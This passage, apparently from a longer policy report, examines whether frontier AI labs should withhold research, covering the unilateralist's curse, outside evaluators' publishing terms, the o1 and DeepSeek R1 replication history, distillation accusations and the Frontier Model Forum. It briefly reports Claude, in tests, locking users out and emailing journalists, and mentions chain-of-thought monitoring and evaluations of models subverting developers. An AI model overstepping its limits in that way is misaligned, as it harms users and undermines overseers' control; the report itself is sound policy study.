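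Bostrom and colleagues derived *p* from errors of judgement. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%.

The chance of publication depends heavily on whether the labs' errors are independent. Researchers at different labs read the same papers, talk to the same experts and move between companies, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five labs always reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 10%. For five labs like these, it probably lies between 10% and the 41% that independent errors would give.

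The remedy doesn't require a formal agreement. Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this situation become less willing to act alone by sharing what they know, deferring to the group, or demanding stronger evidence. In one version of their model, four people who can't communicate do best if each acts only when the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. A lab can adopt a stricter threshold without talking to its competitors, although the calculation assumes that they do the same.

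Scientists have sometimes coordinated openly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Journal screening would do less for frontier AI, because labs can post their findings on their own websites.

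An agreement can also block papers that should be published. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when an action requires everyone's consent, because a single mistaken objection can stop it. If five labs had to approve every safety paper and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful one, they would block 41% of the useful papers. Under a majority vote with the same error rates, they would block fewer than 1%.

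The historical case against acting alone is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that dissidents and mavericks may have done more good than harm, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because people were otherwise too deferential.

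Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought existing institutions often take care of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and put future AI in all three groups. The drug example suggests that if nobody has a reliable way to limit the harm after publication, a lab should give more weight to the silence of others with the same result.

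### Whether one lab's example can start a norm

Defenders of acting alone can reply that somebody has to go first. In 2019 OpenAI cited safety and security concerns when it released its GPT-2 language models in stages and shared them with a small number of research partners. Askell and colleagues mention a similar approach to the Grover models by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and hoped that such experiments would make it less risky for organisations to collaborate on research. The two cases show that careful release can spread beyond one lab, but they don't establish that OpenAI's example led to the Grover decision. They also concern models, which are easier for outsiders to notice than an unpublished paper.

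Public appeals have a poor record when no lab has set an example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to humanity, called on labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that no lab paused. This is evidence that labs won't respond to pressure alone when they would lose by stopping, but it didn't test whether they would follow a leading lab that had stopped.

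Anthropic still lists "example-setting" as a way to promote the safety measures it won't promise to adopt alone, but abandoning a commitment also sets an example. After the company dropped its pause pledge, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought it had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

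Setting an example is most likely to work where it changes what rivals gain. Rivals already have reason to withhold valuable training methods, so they need no example. Nor does an example help with a long pause if a lab gains more by continuing, whatever others do. An example is more likely to work for dangerous results that bring mainly credit, because the credit depends on what other researchers admire. In the earlier two-lab case, suppose researchers began to disapprove of publishing such results, and the credit for publishing alone fell from 3 points to 1.5. A lab that published alone would then get −0.5, less than the 0 it would get if both labs stayed silent. Any lab confident enough that the other would stay silent would then do better to stay silent too.

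But rivals can't follow an example they don't know about, and a lab that announces it is withholding a dangerous result may encourage others to look for it. A lab can set the example more safely by publishing its rule for deciding what to withhold and saying who applies it, as Askell and colleagues recommended. Other labs could then adopt the rule before any of them had a dangerous result to withhold.

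## The case against restriction, whether alone or together

Defenders of openness think the public loses a lot when a careful lab withholds a finding, whereas both arguments so far assume it loses little. Outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the evidence, and safety methods spread largely through papers. If only a few companies understand a powerful technology, they also gain power over everyone who depends on it. On this view, an agreement between labs makes matters worse because it stops the one lab that might have published from doing so.

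The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly is one opponent of restriction. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), he, Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue that AI companies can see how their models behave in use, while independent researchers have to rely on press reports and a few batches of chat logs. The companies hold the user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. They also have good financial reasons to keep this material private and to avoid studying harms in public, since a log that shows bias or manipulation could help a competitor or someone who wants to sue.

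Strauss, O'Reilly and their co-authors propose tiers of access, in which verified academics see limited samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators can demand the rest. Companies that share data and researchers who probe it would both get legal protection. They accept that some information should stay private and object mainly to the company deciding what that is. This makes their position milder than a call to publish everything and, I think, stronger.

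Released weights let outsiders do some checking without anyone's permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists its past assessments in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies, but assessed DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen with "No company involvement". A partnership can give an evaluator internal records that weights don't contain, but the company can refuse the partnership or set conditions on it.

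Papers also carry safety methods from one lab to another. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had used human feedback to train a language model to follow instructions, and by 2025 other researchers had cited the paper about 13,000 times. A careless lab can copy a published safety method as easily as a careful lab can, and its users are safer if it does. Without papers, methods would still spread when researchers talked or changed jobs, but they would reach other labs in San Francisco more easily than labs in China.

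### What an agreement would remove

When labs decide independently whether to publish, inconvenient results are hard to keep secret, as are dangerous ones. Suppose five labs each discover that a widely used safety test misses a certain kind of deception, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one lab decides on its own never to publish, the chance falls to 59%. If all five agree not to publish, it falls to zero.

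Rivalry should also encourage labs to publish, because a lab gains when it exposes a competitor's flaws. It doesn't always do so. DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. But an agreement between labs could remove the incentive altogether, especially for findings that embarrass the whole industry. Some critics already call safety cooperation between labs a cartel.

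This is a strong argument against a broad agreement to publish less, but a much weaker one against a narrow agreement. If labs agreed to withhold only techniques for removing a model's safeguards, and applied the agreement honestly, they could still publish the result about deception.

### What corporate labs publish

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure what the labs study in public. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight topics. They divided credit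 for each paper among institutions in proportion to each one's share of the authors.

Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers were cited 119,845 times, compared with 78,858 for the universities' papers. OpenAI had only 64 papers and Anthropic 62. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', which doesn't suggest that companies neglect safety in what they publish.

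The companies' safety work focused on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones covered areas of real-world use that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found six corporate papers on behavioural problems like flattery and persuasion, and none from either group on addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

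These figures can't show how much the labs are hiding. A lab with no papers on addiction may have studied it and withheld the results, or may never have studied it. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the long documents in which labs report a new model's risks, and they found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. Their citation totals are also sensitive to missing data. The dataset's version of Ouyang and colleagues' paper had no citations attached, and the missing 13,000 would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

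The study has some evidence of growing secrecy. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that competition and DeepMind's move into product work both contributed. But publications also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't have a commercial product like Gemini to protect, so something other than commercial secrecy must explain part of the drop.

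The citation figures also complicate the argument about power, because they measure influence that companies gained by publishing. Strauss and colleagues themselves worry that corporate papers now set the research agenda. More openness would let outsiders check the companies' work, but it wouldn't give a university the computing power or user data to compete.

### Safety research that stays inside

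Labs almost certainly keep some safety research to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a growing number of requirements to meet before publishing, and said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Anthropic researchers described more freedom. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

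It is much less certain why labs don't publish this work, and these accounts are few and mostly anonymous. Most of it probably goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many results are too small to be worth writing up.

Labs also have reasons to keep research to themselves. A lab that sells to businesses can advertise a more reliable model, so a method that makes models reliable is worth keeping from competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude, in some test scenarios, had locked users out of systems and emailed journalists about the users' wrongdoing, the company got hostile press coverage for a problem it had disclosed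 voluntarily.

When a lab withholds safety research, whatever its reason, safety teams elsewhere repeat the work, and other labs may build stronger models without a protection that already exists.

### Whether labs can close selectively

Defenders of restriction can reply that labs can withhold dangerous methods and still publish safety research, much as OpenAI's charter proposed. If labs did this reliably, they would answer most of the case for openness, because outsiders would still get the safety methods and the evidence about risk. They would lose mainly the methods for building stronger or more dangerous systems.

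Sorting papers this way is hard because many findings belong on both sides. Researchers developed training on human feedback, for example, partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Strauss and colleagues count Ouyang and colleagues' paper on the method among the alignment research that helped bring the labs' products to prominence. A lab that withheld the method because it improved capabilities would also have kept a safety method from everyone else, while publishing it as safety research would have helped rivals build better products. Methods for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check raise the same problem today.

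Even an honest reviewer would make mistakes. Suppose a lab finishes 200 safety papers, 10 of them dangerous to publish, and the reviewer judges each paper correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer withholds 9 of the dangerous papers, but also 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the withheld papers are harmless. The review could still be worthwhile, since it prevents nine dangerous publications while the field loses a tenth of the useful work.

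The trade-off looks worse when labs also have commercial reasons to withhold research. Currently, the person who reviews a paper for release usually works for the lab, and outsiders rarely know what a lab has withheld. They couldn't tell if a lab kept another 20 papers secret because they embarrassed the company.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The labs' dealings with outside evaluators test selective restriction fairly directly, because an evaluator's report is safety research by design. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what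 evaluators could publish.

The companies feared for their trade secrets, especially with embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and might take what they learn to a rival. One source told Reuters that the precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another, who knew of past dealings with the labs, said that evaluators may need information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

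*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. The original account relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it has kept a veto in some cases.

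The terms that evaluators published in November are better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if those redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

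Apollo Research, another of the four, has somewhat stronger protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to that information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to attest.

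These terms deal well with the commercial motive to hide bad news, but less well with the motive to protect trade secrets. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that OpenAI's training did not give its models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The evidence is largely training data and records of how OpenAI changed the training, which are among the things a rival would most like to see. Readers may learn what Apollo concluded and that OpenAI removed some of the evidence, but be unable to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

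The ban on publishing about internal models is a more serious gap. A lab may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and that is when outsiders would most want a warning. Some delay is reasonable, since details of an unreleased model could help rivals or attackers. Letting the evaluator publish after a fixed date would address much of that concern and would be easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

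A lab can also limit a report by restricting what the evaluator sees, even if it doesn't edit the text. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

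Companies other than OpenAI do this too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, part of the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

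Selective restriction is therefore possible, and the November terms are a real improvement on letting a lab edit in silence, but the labs still make most of the decisions about what to restrict. Giving those decisions to a government would remove the commercial motive, but it would help outsiders only if they could see the rules. The Trump administration has kept its voluntary framework for testing AI models private. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a letter in which organisations from the left and right asked for its release. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

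## Who gained when one lab stopped publishing

Closing alone backfires on a lab only if its rivals gain something they wouldn't have gained had it published, such as its frustrated researchers or the credit for a discovery it kept quiet. People who warn that closing alone helps rivals may mean only that the rivals will catch up anyway, which would make the restriction futile but leave them no better off than if the lab had published. Extra gains are harder to show than catching up, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had published.

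### How findings get out

Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them, including knowledge of failed attempts, which papers rarely mention. Labs also discover the same things independently, and do so faster once they know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this as a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put much more effort into reproducing a breakthrough after one lab makes it. If one of those other labs then publishes the method, it becomes available to everyone at once.

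Theft is the hardest route to measure, because outsiders usually hear of it only when someone is caught. In March 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

A rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a lab's stronger one. This requires no inside information, only access to the stronger model, which the lab usually sells. The rival gains some of that model's abilities without learning how the lab produced them. An engineer who leaves the lab may know the method but can't take the model along.

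### GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and said it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It published a paper on the design and released a small version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released the full model in November.

By then, outsiders had built their own versions of GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size in August, a little over six months after the announcement. They adapted Grover's published code and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had also rebuilt GPT-2, but he decided not to release his version after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

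This is weak evidence about what happens when a lab keeps its methods secret, since OpenAI had described the method in its paper. The six months mostly reflect how long it took someone with some cloud computing to reproduce the work. No competitor gained much from the delay.

DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 is a better test. When DeepMind showed its results in late 2020, outsiders knew the rough design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team working from that rough design came close to reproducing the model within seven months. The team published its system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind published the full method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much computation.

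### o1 and DeepSeek's recipe

OpenAI disclosed less about o1, the reasoning model it announced on September 12, 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good results. Its graphs show accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

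OpenAI didn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards in any detail. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage, user experience and safety monitoring. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its thoughts presentable.

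Other researchers could still learn from the announcement which approach to pursue. Several groups tried to reproduce o1 that autumn, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) surveys their attempts. One project first had a model search through branching trees of possible solution steps, then trained on the paths it found. In its next report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the project took a shortcut by prompting o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to expand its summaries into fuller reasoning and training an open model from Alibaba on the results. About ten weeks after o1's announcement, the Alibaba model outscored o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI had released, on the AIME. But o1-mini also outscores o1-preview on that exam, so the Alibaba model may not have surpassed the model whose outputs it was trained on.

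DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, along with the weights and a training recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the recipe, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises it. It has four stages:

1. Train the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers, the right format and consistent use of one language.
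3. Have the model generate many answers, keep the best, mix them with material on other tasks (about 800,000 examples in all), and train on the mixture.
4. Use reinforcement learning again on all kinds of requests, adding rewards from a model of human preferences.

In the second stage, the model answers each question several times. DeepSeek's algorithm scores each answer against the others, using (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is that answer's reward. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model can improve this way without anyone showing it how to reason.

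The recipe contains no tree search, so OpenAI's silence probably cost some groups months on a more complicated approach than they needed.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the reasoning examples. R1-Zero learned to reason well, though its text was hard to read and mixed languages. This suggests that DeepSeek didn't need o1's hidden reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek trained the base model on American models' outputs. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to written testimony by Mahmood.

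DeepSeek didn't catch up by using more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

How long OpenAI stayed ahead depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put R1 130 days behind the first public release of a proprietary model with the same score. That is exactly the time between o1's announcement and R1's release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different reasoning tests, on which the original R1 fell 12 points short. By its count, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to close the gap, with an updated R1 in May 2025.

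OpenAI's closest rivals may have needed much less time. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, and finds it plausible. If the rumour is roughly right, OpenAI's secrecy slowed academics and open developers far more than it slowed Anthropic, the lab best placed to compete with it.

OpenAI's silence gave DeepSeek little technical benefit, since a paper from OpenAI in September would have given it a recipe four months earlier. But DeepSeek became famous for publishing a method that OpenAI had kept to itself. Several other Chinese labs then released open models, and Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its commitment to closed ones. When a lab withholds a method, whoever publishes it first gets the credit, which can strengthen a rival even if the secrecy slows that rival's research.

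### DeepMind's lost researchers

A lab that stops publishing could help rivals more directly by driving its own researchers away. Google DeepMind's publication rules, including its six-month embargo on some papers, seem like a good test of this. Outsiders can see where its staff went, but they can't tell whether rivals found the delayed results in the meantime, because they don't know which papers DeepMind delayed.

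Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, shared its figures with Nolan in August 2026. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

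Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. That is plausible, since many of the older staff had joined to do open-ended research. But judging by where they went, freedom to publish doesn't seem to have been most leavers' main concern. Anthropic and OpenAI together hired 39% of them, and both companies also withhold their training methods. Someone who left mainly to publish that kind of work would be unlikely to choose either, although Anthropic might appeal to someone who wanted to publish on safety.

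Pay is an obvious alternative explanation. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Staff also mentioned low morale and frustration over Google's position in the race. DeepMind had moved many people from long-term science to its Gemini products. That shift could have driven out the same researchers even if they had been free to publish everything.

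The fall in the hiring ratio may also be less dramatic than it looks. If 10% of a lab's staff leave each year, the lab makes 12 hires per departure when it grows by 110% a year, and 2 when it grows by 10%. The ratio can therefore fall from 12 to 2 just because a lab is growing more slowly, even if its staff are no keener to leave. Zeki also worked from public information, which may miss some staff.

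Noncompete clauses may have delayed researchers' moves to rival labs. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (April 2025) described clauses that kept some DeepMind staff from joining competitors for months, and some senior researchers for a year on full pay. Google said it used such clauses selectively and in line with market standards. British law allows them if they are reasonable, while California doesn't enforce them. A researcher who resigned over the publication rules in spring 2025 might not have joined a rival until 2026, with knowledge that was a year old. The clauses may also have discouraged people from joining DeepMind, which would lower the hiring ratio even if the publication rules had no effect.

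To separate these causes, Zeki would need quarterly figures from before and after the rules changed, ideally comparing staff who wanted to publish with staff who didn't. On the present evidence, the rules probably contributed to DeepMind's losses, but nobody can say by how much. The case that less careful labs benefited is even weaker, since the largest share of leavers went to Anthropic, which has at least as strong a reputation for caution as DeepMind.

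### Distillation and the American accusations

Distillation can help competitors narrow a lab's lead even if the lab publishes nothing. In strict distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished answers, so they train on those. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

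DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open models, whose results show how much ability distillation can transfer. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that the distillation used about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

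On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Moonshot had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models. They described fake accounts and resellers that disguised where requests came from. Some requests had a model write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, much as the o1 replicators had done.

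The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it. They also accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

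China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

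The American evidence is much stronger on whether companies collected the outputs than on how much they gained from them. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That count doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the exchanges. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but doesn't fully make up for having ten times less. It adds that a developer who wants strong reasoning across many tasks still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. If Epoch AI is right, distillation matters a great deal, but the two people who called it one factor among several are closer to the truth than the agencies were.

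Withholding papers does nothing to stop distillation. Hiding a model's raw reasoning makes distillation harder, though the o1 replicators got around that in ten weeks. A lab could prevent most distillation only by limiting who can use the model. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

### How far behind the followers are

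Most recent estimates put open-weight and Chinese developers three to ten months behind the frontier, a smaller gap than we would expect if withholding research kept rivals away from it. Raschka compared the best open-weight models with the best public proprietary ones on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other measurements, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

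| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months |
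| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer estimates of the lag are probably more accurate. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train for a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, which makes a follower look closer than it is. In their own tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

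The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, most recently 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap on its general measure widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's index of the frontier trend has also risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a follower that stays four months behind is further behind in capability than it would have been in 2023.

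None of these figures measures the effect of withholding research. A lag also reflects computing power, distillation, the follower's own discoveries and the time it takes to train a model. If a rival trails by four months and its training run takes three, secrecy accounts for at most one month of the lag. Even if the leader had published a full explanation on the day of release, the rival would still have needed three months to train its model.

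The figures also count from public release, when the leading lab may have had the model for months. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a rival matched such a model four months after its release, the developer would have had it about eleven months before the rival. That longer lead matters most for safety, because it includes the months of testing before release.

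The overall trend is also inconclusive. American labs have become more secretive about training since 2023, and Chinese models haven't fallen much further behind. Secrecy might achieve little, or the American labs might have had a smaller lead if they had kept publishing. Over the same period, Chinese developers improved their own methods and, if the American agencies are right, distilled on a much larger scale.

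### How much time silence buys

When a lab announces an advance but withholds some of the details others need to copy it, capable outsiders seem to take roughly four to nine months to match it or come close. They took six months with GPT-2, seven with AlphaFold 2, and between four and eight and a half with o1. Withholding details gains the lab less time than that, because outsiders would have needed time to train a model even with a full paper. If training takes three months, OpenAI gained between one and six months on open developers by withholding o1's method, and perhaps only weeks on Anthropic. That is long enough for a round of testing, but probably too short for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example.

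Secrets probably last longer than these cases suggest, because outsiders rarely learn about the ones that were kept. All three labs also announced what they had achieved, so rivals learned that it was possible and roughly how to do it. A technique that only makes training cheaper, like the compute multipliers Anthropic described to investors, might stay secret for longer. Customers see a better or cheaper model but can't tell which technique is responsible. A rival could distill that model to get some of its abilities, but wouldn't learn how to train the next one more cheaply. The technique could still leak through theft or staff who move to other labs.

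A dangerous finding that a lab doesn't want to sell, such as a general method for removing other models' safeguards, might also stay secret longer, because the lab needn't announce it and there is no product for others to distil. But none of these cases tests that, and any other lab that made the same discovery could end the secrecy by publishing, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models.

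## Whether labs can keep an agreement among themselves

When several labs are close to the same dangerous finding, they can keep it secret only by agreeing to withhold it, and no frontier labs have announced such an agreement. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share safety information with one another.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director. This dependence on its members leaves the Forum poorly placed to punish one that breaks an agreement.

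In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they operate.
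- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to use shared information for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, they can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test and repair their own safeguards. A lab that learns of a dangerous capability this way isn't supposed to use the information to build a stronger product, but the Forum doesn't explain how anyone would detect a violation.

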